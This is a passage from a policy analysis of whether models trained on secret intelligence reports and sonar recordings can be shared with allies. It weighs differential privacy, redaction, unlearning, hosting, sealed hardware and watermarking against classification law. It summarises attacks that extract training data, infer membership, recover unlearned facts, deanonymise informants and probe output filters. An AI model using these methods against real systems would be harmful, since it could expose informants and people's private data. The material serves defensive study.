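Most fine-tuning experiments use an ε between 3 and 16, where the mathematical limit is loose or meaningless. Defenders of these values reply that the models leak very little in practice. Noor and colleagues repeated their test with planted addresses and phone numbers on privately trained models. With ε = 5, they recovered nothing from any of four models in 9,600 attempts, even when a secret occurred 50 times. Ten random tries per secret also failed, as did attacks on models with ε = 3 and ε = 8. Clipping without noise was far less reliable. It delayed the leaks in two models, but recovery from Llama 3.2 1B still reached 100 per cent at 50 repetitions, and for Gemma 3 1B clipping raised the recovery rate from 61.7 to 83.3 per cent.

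Protection in practice can be better than the guarantee because the limit must hold even against an attacker who knows every other record and has the ideal test, whereas B has neither that knowledge nor that test.

Critics answer that A then has no proof, only the kind of evidence it could get by attacking an ordinary model. A secret that occurs 50 times under ε = 5 has a combined ε of 250, so the mathematics does not explain why Noor and colleagues failed to extract it. Their attacker could only query the model, whereas B would hold the weights. They also found almost no difference between ε = 3, 5 and 8, which could mean all three settings are safe or the attacks were too weak to reveal a difference.

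Marek's team used a stronger attack. They fine-tuned Pythia 1B, whose original training data is public, and ran two membership tests on the result. The table shows the average AUC, where 0.5 is chance, for data that resembled the original training text and for data that didn't.

| ε | Stronger test, similar data | Stronger test, different data | Weaker test, similar data | Weaker test, different data |
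|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Someone who ran only the weaker test would have concluded that ε = 8 was safe, but the stronger test still found a clear trace, though a much fainter one than ordinary training leaves. Leakage at the same ε was somewhat higher when the new data resembled the old, even with no overlap. A's reports are ordinary prose about foreign affairs, much like the news articles in any public model's training data, so A should expect leakage nearer the higher figures.

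The AUC in the last row is higher than the roughly 0.55 that any test should be able to reach if the training really has an ε of 0.1. Marek and colleagues report the best score from a search over the test's settings, and their single reference model was trained on other records from the same collection. Either could have inflated the score, or the software may have added less protection than claimed.

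The critics are right on the main point for A. Differential privacy is attractive because its guarantee would hold against methods that B's successors invent by 2051, and an ε of 8 does not give A that protection. Training with an ε of 8 is still a sensible precaution, but A would have to test it like any other.

### Checking the implementation

An auditor can test whether software delivers the ε that its makers claim. The auditor prepares two datasets that differ in one record, runs the training many times on each, and tries to tell from each result which dataset went in. Rearranging the membership limit gives the smallest ε that is consistent with the auditor's success:

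ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate)

Suppose the developer claims ε = 2, and the auditor's test correctly identifies 30 per cent of members while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of non-members. The formula gives about 3.4, so the claim is wrong, provided the auditor made enough runs to measure both rates reliably. An audit that finds no violation is much weaker evidence, because a better test might have found one.

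*Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) audited four published methods, three of which use Opacus, a software library from Meta. All four leaked more than their stated guarantee allowed. The fault was in the step that divides the noisy total by the number of records. The usual proof covers only the total, but the divisor also depends on the data. If one extra record changes it from 100 to 101, the noise in every weight becomes about 1 per cent smaller. This change is too small to notice in one weight, but in a model with millions of weights an attacker can measure the spread of the noise precisely. The attacker can then tell whether the extra record was there, which the guarantee is supposed to hide.

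A can avoid this fault by dividing by a fixed number chosen in advance. Noor's team also relied on Opacus, so the ε it stated may be slightly too low. Checking for other faults is harder. Wang and colleagues used small datasets in their audits because thorough audits take too much computing on large ones, and A could not train a model with 70 billion weights thousands of times. It would have to audit single steps and small versions of the model, and rely on careful code review for the rest.

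Government C would also have to take A's word that A used DP-SGD. Jiménez López, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues (2023), in *Can we infer the presence of Differential Privacy in Deep Learning*, point out that someone who receives a finished model has no established way to check. They trained 160,000 small image classifiers, half of them with DP-SGD, and found that another classifier could distinguish the two kinds by their weights. If the method works on large language models, it might let C detect a false claim that A used DP-SGD, but it would not show whether ε was 2 or 200.

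Commercial claims need the same scrutiny. In March 2025, NIST, the US standards institute, issued guidelines on differential privacy to help organisations judge such claims. The guidelines give the example of a vendor who promises that its software makes it impossible to identify anyone in a database.

### What lies outside the guarantee

Differential privacy permits a model to reveal whatever is true of the dataset as a whole. In a presentation of NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, Near, Darais and colleagues define a good analysis partly as one that yields useful information about the population. Such information can itself be secret for A, and property inference remains possible at any useful ε.

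The noise also does not hide the sonar classifier's list of classes. A chose the list before training, so DP-SGD does not change it, and B can still see that Dogwood is missing.

The noise may even make it easier for B to infer which classes A has few recordings of. Jiménez López and colleagues note that private training loses more accuracy when some classes have far fewer examples than others. With 1,000 recordings of Alder and 10 of Cedar, the model would probably still recognise Alder but almost never Cedar. Each Cedar recording would be well protected, but the gap between the model's scores on Alder and Cedar would make it clearer to B than it would be without the noise that A has very few Cedar recordings.

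## Cleaning the data and restricting access to the model

Premise 4, that protection lasts, is much harder to satisfy once an ally, B, has the weights. If someone later invents a better attack, A cannot take the weights back. If A instead runs the model on its own computers and only answers B's queries, it can block the attack or switch the model off, though it cannot take back the answers B already has.

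According to RAND (2024), an American research organisation, at least one and arguably two of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly by 2024. Its researchers expect the size of the most advanced models to make theft easier to notice. This protects A's 140-gigabyte language model a little, but A's 20-megabyte sonar classifier would fit in an email attachment.

### Removing duplicates

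Models are more likely to memorise repeated text, so an easy precaution is to include each passage in the training data only once. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, generated text from models trained on web pages and counted how often training passages reappeared. A passage that occurred ten times in the training data appeared in the output about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. A model trained on a web collection with exact repeats removed reproduced about a twentieth as much training text as one trained on the full collection.

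A should expect a smaller gain from deduplication. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023) found that fine-tuned models leaked personal details roughly in proportion to how often those details occurred in the training data, so halving the copies would only halve the leak. Some details that occurred only once still leaked. Deduplication also barely weakened one of the three membership tests that Kandpal and colleagues tried. That test compares the model with a second language model, and B can use the public model that A started from as the second one.

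The larger problem is deciding what counts as a duplicate. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* describes a typical method, which cuts texts into overlapping runs of five tokens and groups any two texts whose sets of runs overlap by at least 80 per cent. Removing these near-copies is worthwhile because they add to memorisation at about 0.8 times the rate of exact copies, according to a 2024 study cited in *Merlin* (2026). But ten officers' reports about one informant may share little except the name, so the software would keep all ten. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) warns that the method does not remove private data such as bank passwords, which should never be in a training set.

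### Redacting names and sources

If A removes every occurrence of a name from the data before training, nobody can extract that name from the model, now or in 2051. But it is hard to find everything that needs to be removed.

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, masked personal information in medical and legal conversations with a widely used Microsoft tool before fine-tuning a model on them. The tool found email addresses more reliably than places, and it left nearly half the mentions of places unmasked. It also mistook some medication quantities for dates of birth. Training on the redacted text made the model worse at tasks that required details the user had supplied. In these tasks, it wrote placeholders such as "PERSON" in 36 per cent of its medical answers and 15 per cent of its legal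 ones, while the model trained on the original text never did.

Sensitive facts that a reader can infer are harder to remove than names. In *RedacBench*, Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026) had 11 language models redact 514 texts, including emails from Hillary Clinton's time as US secretary of state. They listed 8,053 facts that a reader could infer from the texts, marked those that a written security policy protected, and used another model to judge which facts survived redaction. The table gives the range across the 11 models.

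| Method | Sensitive facts removed | Other facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking words | 36–52% | 73–85% |
| Rewriting the text once | 47–72% | 49–75% |
| Rewriting it twice | 57–81% | 38–65% |

The most thorough redactor still left about a fifth of the sensitive facts and removed more than three-fifths of the non-sensitive ones. Newer models would probably redact better, but they would also be better at working out what had been redacted.

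Suppose three of A's reports credit "a source with direct access" with accounts of three meetings. Eight people attended the first, six the second and seven the third, but only one person attended all three. Although A has removed the name from every report, B can still identify the informant from the attendance lists. AI agents can do much of this matching. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested them on film ratings from which Netflix had removed the customers' names. When given the least information per customer, the agents identified 79.2 per cent of the people, compared with 56.0 per cent for an older matching method. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked 6 of 24 interviews with scientists in a public dataset to particular published works. Both attacks used public evidence, but an intelligence service could also use its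 own files.

B would first have to get the context out of the model, unless A had already sent it redacted copies of the reports. If A trains on the originals, B could use those copies and the model to work out what was redacted. In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, the attacker had the redacted training texts and a list of 100 candidate names for each gap. Using the fine-tuned model, the attacker picked the right name 70 per cent of the time for court judgments and 50 per cent for company emails. A therefore has to redact the training data at least as thoroughly as the copies it sends to allies.

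The sonar classifier's training data needs a different kind of cleaning. In *Reconciling exports and sovereignty in the context of AI-enabled systems*, a position paper from the defence company Thales, Addad, Blanchette and colleagues recommend removing sensor specifications and the places and times of missions. This barely affects the classifier, because it works from the sound. They also advise leaving out highly sensitive outliers, but A's only recording of a rare submarine is an outlier, and it may be the reason B wants the model.

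#### Discouraging the model from storing single records

A can also change the training so that the model learns less from any one report. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) splits the data into two halves and trains a reference model on one of them. The real model trains on the other half, with a penalty whenever it gives a token much more probability than the reference does. Both models learn the patterns that occur in both halves, so the real model isn't penalised for learning them. On student essays and clinical cases, this brought memorisation close to that of an untrained model with little loss of usefulness. Stopping the training early was less effective for rare details.

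The method assumes that each secret appears in only one half of the data, so it protects a source mentioned once better than one mentioned repeatedly. If an informant appears in ten reports, the chance that a random split puts all ten in the same half is 1 in 512. In most other splits, the reference model also learns the informant's name, so the penalty has little effect.

### Putting a second model in between

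Another approach is to release a model that has never processed a secret record. With synthetic data, A trains a generator on the real reports, has it write invented ones, and trains the released model on those. *The Canary's Echo* (2025) tested whether someone with only the invented text could tell which real records the generator was trained on, and concluded that such text can leak significant information. Unusual records were harder to detect because the generator seldom writes anything like them. This helps to protect a name that occurs once, but a name that appears in many real reports will probably appear in the invented ones too. The invented reports will probably also show what proportion of the real ones rely on intercepts. A could limit leaks about individual records by training the generator with differential privacy.

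In distillation, A's private model (the teacher) answers harmless questions, and A trains a new model (the student) on the answers. *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that students still reveal which records their teachers trained on, to a degree that depends on the distillation technique. The risk also depends a lot on whether the teacher passes on only its answer or a probability for every possible answer, such as 90 per cent Alder, 8 per cent Birch and 2 per cent Cedar. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) found that students trained on such probabilities can learn facts that the teacher had memorised, even when those facts were not in the students' own training examples.

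For the sonar classifier, that leak also makes the method useful. If the teacher labels only public recordings of merchant ships, the student can learn about Cedar only through the small probabilities the teacher gives it. If A passes on only the top answer, the student will probably never learn to recognise a Cedar.

A also has to audit the student with the right test. In one newer form of distillation, the student writes a text and the teacher, which has access to a private record, supplies the probabilities of the next words. Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) found in *Leaky Students* that tests on fixed reference answers often missed signs of those records that appeared when the student wrote new text.

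### Making a trained model forget

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never processed certain data. Exact unlearning retrains the model without that data. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls this computationally infeasible for large language models, but A could avoid repeating the original training by downloading the public model again and fine-tuning it on the remaining reports. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights, often with training steps that raise the loss on the unwanted text rather than lower it.

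Approximate unlearning methods often hide information without removing it. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, trained a model to recite invented details of 400 people, then used five unlearning methods to try to make it forget some of those details. After one method, the model answered questions about postcodes with nonsense, but the method had made the correct letters and digits the least likely ones. By choosing the least likely character at each position, the researchers recovered nearly 97 per cent of the postcodes. That figure comes from only five people, but the technique also worked on other details and on a second model. It revealed nothing on a model retrained without the data.

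Further training can also undo unlearning. Deeb and Roger (*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, 2024) retrained models on some of the forgotten facts and recovered 88 per cent of the original accuracy on others that could not be guessed from the first set. Doshi and Stickland (*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, 2024) restored almost all the lost performance by training on unrelated text. These experiments tested knowledge from a model's original training. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts from later fine-tuning are easier to remove, which would favour A if they are right. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, 2026) propose a method that resists retraining better by changing parts of the model's internal representations that retraining does not easily restore.

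#### Two versions in the same hands

Suppose A has already sent B the model when government C withdraws its consent. A removes C's reports and sends a corrected version, but B keeps the old one. B can now compare the two versions for clues about C's reports.

*TRACE* (2026) describes an attack of this kind. The vectors that represent individual tokens change only for tokens involved in the unlearning, which gives the attacker a short list of words. The attacker then builds sentences from that list, favouring those that are likely under the old model and unlikely under the new one. With no prior knowledge of the removed texts, the researchers fully reconstructed 61 to 96 per cent of them, depending on the model, the texts and the unlearning method. The models had up to 13 billion weights.

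Full retraining doesn't solve this problem. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) reports that an attacker with the models from before and after exact unlearning extracted more of the removed data than an attacker with only the old model. On one set of texts, the success rate rose from 11.4 to 24.9 per cent for one model and from 42.4 to 49.6 per cent for another. A can safely correct a model that it hosts if it keeps the old version private. If B holds the weights, a correction works only if B deletes its old copy, which A cannot check.

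### Hosting the model

Besides logging B's queries, A can limit their number, filter the answers and withhold the probabilities that many attacks need. The model's answers may still reveal secret data. Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which customers can reach only through Google's servers, then gave it just people's names. The right email address was among its 50 best guesses 13.2 per cent of the time, compared with 5.5 per cent before fine-tuning. Their method used the probabilities that Google's interface returns, and A could withhold these from B.

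Query limits give less protection than they seem to. In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, 15,000 queries to a model fine-tuned on court judgments recovered 23 per cent of the personal details in its training data. If B has 50 analysts who each ask 30 questions a day, they reach 15,000 in ten working days, so a limit low enough to stop the attack would also keep the analysts from doing their work. The first answers were also the most reliable, with about half the details in the first 500,000 tokens genuine, compared with 30 per cent after 4 million. Logging may help more, since the attack sent thousands of empty prompts, which no analyst would do.

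An output filter can reveal secrets. If it blocks only the names of real informants, B can ask about everyone on a ministry's staff list and see which answers it blocks. A filter that blocks all personal names avoids this but makes the assessments less useful. B could also save A's answers and train its own student model on them, and A would have no control over that copy.

Hosting also requires B to trust A. A can learn from B's questions which ministries B is watching and what B doesn't know, and A can end the service whenever it likes. Some European governments, for example, lost access to Mythos this year. B also needs a secure connection that works whenever its staff need the model.

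### Sealed hardware

Sealed hardware is meant to let someone run a model without being able to read it. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that even the computer's administrator cannot read. Before releasing the key to the model, the owner checks a signed report of the hardware and software, a step known as attestation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Nvidia extends this protection to the chips that run large models. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the slowdown at under 7 per cent for a model with 8 billion weights and close to zero for one with 70 billion, the size of A's model.

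If A hosts the model, sealed hardware can hide B's questions from A. But A then loses its logs, unless both countries agree on monitoring software that runs inside the sealed area and B uses attestation to check that A has not changed it.

If B runs the model, the seal has to protect A's weights from the owner of the machine, which is much harder. *CloakLM* (2026) points out that the weights lie unencrypted in the memory of Nvidia's chips, where access rules keep out other software. Someone who opens the chip and probes the memory could bypass those rules. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), Nvidia's design does not try to stop such sophisticated physical attacks. That is reasonable for a bank that rents computers from a cloud company, but B's government would own the building, employ the engineers and have no deadline.

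For small devices, *Tessera* (2026) proposes keeping the model's weights encrypted in main memory and decrypting them only inside the processor, so that a thief who freezes or taps the memory chips cannot read the weights. This would suit the sonar classifier. Addad and colleagues caution that protected areas inside processors depend on particular hardware makers and can leak information through side channels, which are physical traces such as timing or power use.

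### Marks that trace a leaked copy

A can put a different hidden mark in each ally's copy, so that a leaked model shows whose copy it was. ORNL's TraMark hides the mark in a small region of the model, and the owner can read it by querying the model, without seeing the weights. In the laboratory's tests, TraMark identified the source of a leak almost perfectly. A thief may try to remove a mark by training the model further or rounding its weights, but most of the marked language models in *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) kept their marks through both. Two allies could also compare their copies to locate the marks, so *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) designs marks to withstand this.

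A mark helps only if A can query the leaked copy. It may deter B from passing the model to a contractor who sells a product based on it, but a foreign navy that studies a stolen classifier in its own laboratory will never let A query it.

### Where each model should run

A can host the language model and let B query it over a network, because B's analysts work at desks with secure connections and an hour's interruption would do little harm to their work. A could put the computers in its embassy in B's capital, which would shorten the connection and keep the machines under A's control. B would receive text without probabilities, and A would log the queries under rules that both accept. Before training, A should still leave out the reports that name informants and those from C, because B can extract some of the training data by querying the model.

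The sonar classifier may have to run on B's aircraft rather than on A's computers. Sending the sound from one sonobuoy, at 10,000 two-byte samples a second, would take 160 kilobits a second, and 30 buoys would need nearly 5 megabits. A satellite link could carry that, but the aircraft's transmissions might give away its position, and an enemy could jam them. B would also be sending A its sonobuoy data, which would reveal information about B's sensors.

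A could encrypt the classifier, load it into sealed hardware before each flight and have B's ground crew erase it afterwards. This would protect the weights fairly well against a thief or someone who recovers a wreck, but less well against B. It would not hide what B can learn by using the classifier normally, such as the list of classes.

The remaining safeguard is to choose which recordings to train the model on. Addad and colleagues describe a separate export model, which the supplier trains only on data that the country of origin has approved. A could train its version on recordings it has already exchanged with B and recordings from microphones it has since removed. If all its Cedar recordings came from a microphone still in place, A would have to leave Cedar out and tell B's crews that the class is missing.

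## Releasability: who decides whether a model may be shared

Premise 5 is that everyone who supplied the data allows the release. Even a model that leaked nothing would need that permission. American officials follow detailed rules when they give a secret document to an ally, but the main public rules don't cover the weights of a model trained on such documents. An official asked to share one has to work out which document rules apply, and that depends largely on whether the model still contains the documents or is something new.

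### How a secret document reaches an ally

Suppose A is the United States. Many of its 100,000 reports carry a marking that limits who may receive them, as well as a classification level. A report marked NOFORN ("not releasable to foreign nationals") may not be shared with any foreign government. One marked REL TO, followed by a list such as "USA, AUS, GBR", may be shared with the countries listed. ORCON ("originator controlled") means that the agency that produced the report must approve any wider distribution and any use of its contents in another product. An agency that wants to train a model on another agency's ORCON reports may therefore need that agency's approval before training starts.

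Executive Order 13526 sets looser rules for sharing classified information within the government than outside it. One agency may pass another's classified information to a third US agency without the originator's consent, unless the originator has marked it as needing prior approval. An agency may pass it to a foreign government only if a statute, directive or instruction from the president allows it, or if the originating agency consents. Anyone who sends classified information outside the executive branch must also make sure that the recipient protects it as well as the government does.

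Classified military information, which would probably include the sonar classifier, falls under the National Disclosure Policy. According to Aftergood (2017), in *Sharing Classified Info with Foreign Governments*, the head of the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency told Congress in 2016 that this policy forbids release to a foreign government without an explicit authorisation and an information-sharing agreement. Under the general conditions in Pentagon Directive 5230.11, disclosure must serve American policy, the recipient must protect the information about as well as the United States does, and the benefit must at least match the information's value. Officials may also disclose only what the purpose requires. This last condition is hard to meet with a model, because officials can't release only some of the weights as they could release a few pages of a report.

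The committee that runs the policy can grant exceptions. Between 2007 and 2011 the Missile Defense Agency asked three times for permission to show Russia classified information about missile defence tests. The committee allowed only oral and visual disclosure under controlled conditions, and Russia sent observers to two of the three tests. American intelligence agencies likewise distinguish disclosure, which lets a foreign official see or hear information, from release, which gives them a copy to keep. If A runs the model and B only reads its answers, this is close to disclosure, while transferring the weights is release. An official could therefore let B query a model but refuse to hand over its weights.

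#### Nuclear data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 governs information about the design of nuclear weapons, and the executive order does not change that law. This information, called Restricted Data, is secret from the moment anyone creates it, without an official having to classify it. The United States can share it with an ally only under a special agreement, such as the one it made with Britain in 1958.

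Zhang and Henderson, in *AI "Born Secret"?*, argue that a model's weights might be "born secret" if people could retrieve nuclear information from them. If the developer could stop the model from revealing that information, perhaps only its outputs would be secret, but they consider such filtering extremely difficult once others hold the weights. They also discuss a 1979 case in which the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, pieced together from public sources. The government argued that presenting certain concepts together for the first time was dangerous, and a judge blocked publication. A language model also combines facts from many documents, so it might produce Restricted Data that none of its training reports contained. A can reduce this risk by leaving every report on weapon design out of the training data, but it can't remove the physics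 that the public model already learned.

### Consent in Britain, NATO and intelligence partnerships

Britain uses three classification levels, OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET, and its caveat "UK EYES ONLY" serves roughly the same purpose as NOFORN. British policy requires departments to protect material received from foreign partners under the terms of the relevant agreements. In a 1997 security agreement, NATO members promised not to disclose one another's classified information to non-members without the originator's consent.

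The 1946 British–American agreement on communications intelligence, the origin of the Five Eyes, goes further. Each side promised not to act with a third party on the subject without the other's agreement. The present terms are not public. If they are still that broad, sharing any model trained on jointly collected intercepts would require a partner's consent, whether or not the weights contain any of the messages.

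Releasability rests on what British judges call the control principle, under which the country that obtained a piece of intelligence controls what others do with it. The principle is strong but not absolute. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal ordered the government to publish seven paragraphs summarising American reports on the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a British resident whom the United States had held at Guantánamo Bay. It did so largely because an American judge had already made the substance public. The White House still objected that the ruling would complicate intelligence sharing. A government that passes on a partner's secrets in a model might never face a court, but it could expect the partner to send it less intelligence in future.

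### Does a model contain its training data?

The executive order gives an official two ways to classify A's language model, and they lead to different results.

The official could treat training as derivative classification. The order defines this as "incorporating, paraphrasing, restating, or generating in new form" information that is already classified, and its definition of information covers any physical form, so a file of numbers can qualify. The definition fits well if the model has memorised a report, because someone can get the text back out, but badly if the report only made the model slightly better at writing in the house style. If the model is a derivative product, A must carry over the markings of the sources, attach a list of all 100,000 and keep the model secret for as long as any of them must stay secret, which could be decided by a single report that names an informant.

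Alternatively, the official could treat the weights as new information. Someone with original classification authority would then have to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. Under the order, information is not classified if there is significant doubt about the need to classify it, and it gets the lower level if there is significant doubt about the level, so doubt would favour release. This wouldn't help with reports from government C, because the order presumes that unauthorised disclosure of foreign government information causes damage.

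The rule on compilations covers only items that are individually unclassified, so it doesn't apply to a model trained on secret reports. It would matter for the Pentagon's planned trial with commercial satellite images. Anybody can buy the images, but a model trained on the Pentagon's selection might reveal which sites the Pentagon watches.

The order also requires agencies to mark which portions of a document are classified, so an official can delete two NOFORN paragraphs and release the rest. A can't do the same with a model by marking one weight NOFORN and another REL TO, because each weight reflects thousands of reports.

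#### The American test for AI models

*ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), comes closest to a public answer. It binds only the American intelligence agencies, which ODNI coordinates. It requires an official with original classification authority to set the classification of an AI system, its contents and its outputs, and to consider compilation. Each agency's chief AI officer must also decide whether there is a "reasonable potential" that the system will reveal or reconstruct classified material it has processed.

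If a model could reveal the data it was exposed to, staff must give its outputs the highest classification and the strictest markings of any of that data. If it couldn't, they classify each output as they would the same text written without AI. The model must run on computers approved for both the data it could reveal and "the capabilities that the AI itself reveals".

Because of the rule on outputs, hosting the model only partly solves the releasability problem. If one of the 100,000 reports is marked NOFORN and A's model has the potential to reveal classified data, every answer starts out as NOFORN, even a summary of yesterday's newspapers. Staff may mark an answer differently if established guidance supports it, but someone has to check. If B's 50 analysts each ask 30 questions a day and each check takes five minutes, A would need about 16 full-time reviewers.

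The sonar classifier might pass the test on revealing data, since few people would expect to recover a recording from it. But its class list and its accuracy on faint sounds reveal what A's microphones can do, which the clause on capabilities covers. So A would have to keep the classifier on secret systems even if A classified each answer as ordinary crew information.

ICD 505's test conflicts with what both American contractors tell their customers. Amaya and McDonald write that a model inherits the classification of its data, but the directive makes the strictest treatment depend on what the model can reveal. GDIT's assurance that teams can share models without revealing the data would hold only after an official had judged what the particular model could reveal. The directive leaves the method for judging this to guidelines that the intelligence agencies' chief AI officer was to develop,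 and it sets no numerical threshold for "reasonable potential".

The directive may also be due for revision. It took its risk-management rules from a memorandum that President Biden signed in October 2024. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded that memorandum "and associated guidance" and told agencies to update their policies. ICD 505 was still on ODNI's list of directives in July 2026. Its test for revealing classified data may well survive a revision, because the test rests mainly on ordinary classification law, which NSPM-11 did not change.

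#### What data protection and copyright law add

Privacy regulators also have to decide whether a model contains its training data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, said in its Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A developer can call a model anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract people's data from it, directly or through queries, is insignificant, considering all the means reasonably likely to be used. Regulators decide case by case and expect the developer to document the evidence.

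This test resembles the one in ICD 505, since both depend on what people can extract from a model. The European test is more useful to A because it takes into account who might attack and by what means. For an ally's signals intelligence agency, the means reasonably likely to be used include the weights, further training and redacted copies of the reports.

Two copyright rulings from November 2025 seem to contradict each other on whether a model contains copies of its training data. In a case brought by GEMA, the German music rights society, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of nine song lyrics, which they reproduced in answer to simple prompts. The court held this even though the lyrics existed only as probabilities spread over the weights. In London, the High Court rejected a claim by Getty Images that the image generator Stable Diffusion was itself an infringing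 copy of Getty's photographs, because the model did not store the photographs and never had.

The two rulings differ mostly because the facts of the cases differed. GEMA showed that particular texts came out of the models, whereas Getty did not argue that the weights stored its pictures. Neither ruling was final, since the English judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this point and the Munich judgment was open to appeal when issued.

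Together, the rulings suggest that an official could ask of each record whether the model contains it, since a model may contain report 4,071 and not report 4,072. But copyright protects wording, and a secret is usually a fact. If A's model revealed in new wording that an engineer at a named plant was an informant, it would not infringe copyright but could still get the engineer killed. The European privacy test is closer to A's problem because it protects information about a person however it is phrased. None of these civil tests covers facts about A's collection as a whole, such as which submarines it has never recorded.

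### One supplier's veto

Suppose A's reports divide up as follows. The figures are invented.

| Reports | Number | May A give them to B? |
|---|---|---|
| REL TO a list that includes B | 70,000 | Yes |
| NOFORN | 22,000 | No |
| ORCON, from another of A's agencies | 6,000 | Only if that agency agrees |
| Supplied by government C | 2,000 | Only if C agrees |

A could give B the 70,000 releasable reports without the others, but it can't give B only the releasable part of a model trained on all 100,000. Suppose A's own agencies cleared all their reports and only C refused. C's reports are 2 per cent of the total, but nothing in the executive order makes an originator's control depend on its share. A can't simply delete C's reports from the weights, and unlearning does not reliably remove what the model learned from them. C can therefore veto the release of the whole model.

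The American regulation that puts the order into practice, ISOO's *Classified National Security Information* (2010), requires an agency to get the originating government's consent before giving that government's information to a third country, if an agreement demands that consent. A might reply that it is giving B a model, not C's information, but the strength of that argument depends on what the model can reveal. If each of C's reports held one secret and B had the text leading up to it, B could recover between 6 and 596 secrets at the rates Noor and colleagues found for models tuned for usefulness, so C would have good reason to insist on its veto.

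With more suppliers, the chance that someone refuses rises quickly. If ten governments had each contributed reports and each was 90 per cent likely to agree, independently of the others, all ten would agree only about 35 per cent of the time.

Even asking C for permission reveals that A wants to share intelligence tools with B. If A tells B that the deal failed because a partner objected, B learns that A has such a partner and may guess which one. The executive order reflects this danger, since its definition of foreign government information includes joint arrangements that the parties have agreed to keep confidential.

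C's veto doesn't stop A from making another model by fine-tuning the public model again on the other 98,000 reports. A could also keep releasable and restricted training separate from the start. When only a small part of a document is classified, the order tells officials to put that part in a separate addendum where practicable. A could do something similar by training one LoRA adapter only on the 70,000 releasable reports and another on everything, then giving the first to B and keeping the second. This works only if A never merges the two adapters and never uses the restricted one to generate training text for the releasable one.

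If C agrees, its consent has to cover more than consent to a document release normally does. B may retrain the model on its own reports, compress it, or use its answers to train something new. An agreement that covers only "the model" would leave open which of these derived models C permits, whether B's contractors may hold them, and what happens when C ends the arrangement.

### What American law provides for weights

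Congress has addressed the sharing of weights, but only among American agencies. Section 6602 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2025) gives the intelligence agencies' chief information officer a year to identify commonly used AI systems that other agencies could reuse with little change. Each agency's chief AI officer must then adopt a policy that promotes sharing the key components, including "models and model weights". The duty applies only as far as it is practical and consistent with protecting intelligence sources and methods.

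That exception could cover either of A's models. The section doesn't define when weights endanger a source, so an agency that wants to keep its model can cite the exception, and an agency that wants to share can say it found no danger. Still, Congress evidently does not regard weights trained by an intelligence agency as automatically too sensitive to leave the agency.

NSPM-11 also gave the Pentagon, the energy department and the intelligence leadership 120 days to start joint exchanges of AI data and models, accessible from several separately secured networks. It orders a strategy for sharing findings about threatening foreign AI with allies, but does not cover sharing American models with them.

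These documents contain no public American rule for classifying weights trained on secret data or for releasing them to another country. ISOO's March 2026 notice advises agencies to bring their classification and technology staff together but doesn't mention weights. ICD 505 allows the intelligence agencies to share AI with foreign partners where existing policy permits, but that policy was written for documents. NSPM-11 has a classified annex, and unpublished agreements such as those behind AUKUS may well contain terms on models. B's negotiators might know of such rules, but the public can't check them.

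Intelligence agencies must also follow Executive Order 12333 and guidelines approved by the attorney general when they handle information about American citizens. In November 2024 ODNI told agencies that if they fine-tune a model on such information, the usual rules on its use, querying, retention and dissemination apply. Feldman (2026), in *The Collection Fallacy*, argues that these rules make no sense for weights. For example, an agency can delete a person's file from a database after five years but has no equivalent operation for a model. Feldman expects cautious lawyers to read the guidance as a ban on fine-tuning, which would push agencies towards commercial models they can't inspect. ODNI promised to review the guidance every six months but had issued no public revision when Feldman wrote.

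### Secrecy by default or release on evidence

Amaya and McDonald's default gives a model the highest classification in its training data. The best reason for this rule is that A can later share a model it wrongly withheld, but it can't get back weights it wrongly sent to B. The rule is also easy to apply, because an official needs only the list of training records, not an expert's opinion on how much the model has memorised. And it matches the practice for documents, which take the classification of their most secret paragraph.

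Under this rule, almost no useful model could go to an ally. If only one report in 10,000 is closed to B, a collection of 100,000 has about ten such reports, and one is enough to block the model. Officials would also withhold models that reveal nothing, although the order forbids them to classify information unless they can describe the damage its disclosure could cause. If the rule stops allies from sharing a model that recognises submarines, some submarines will go undetected.

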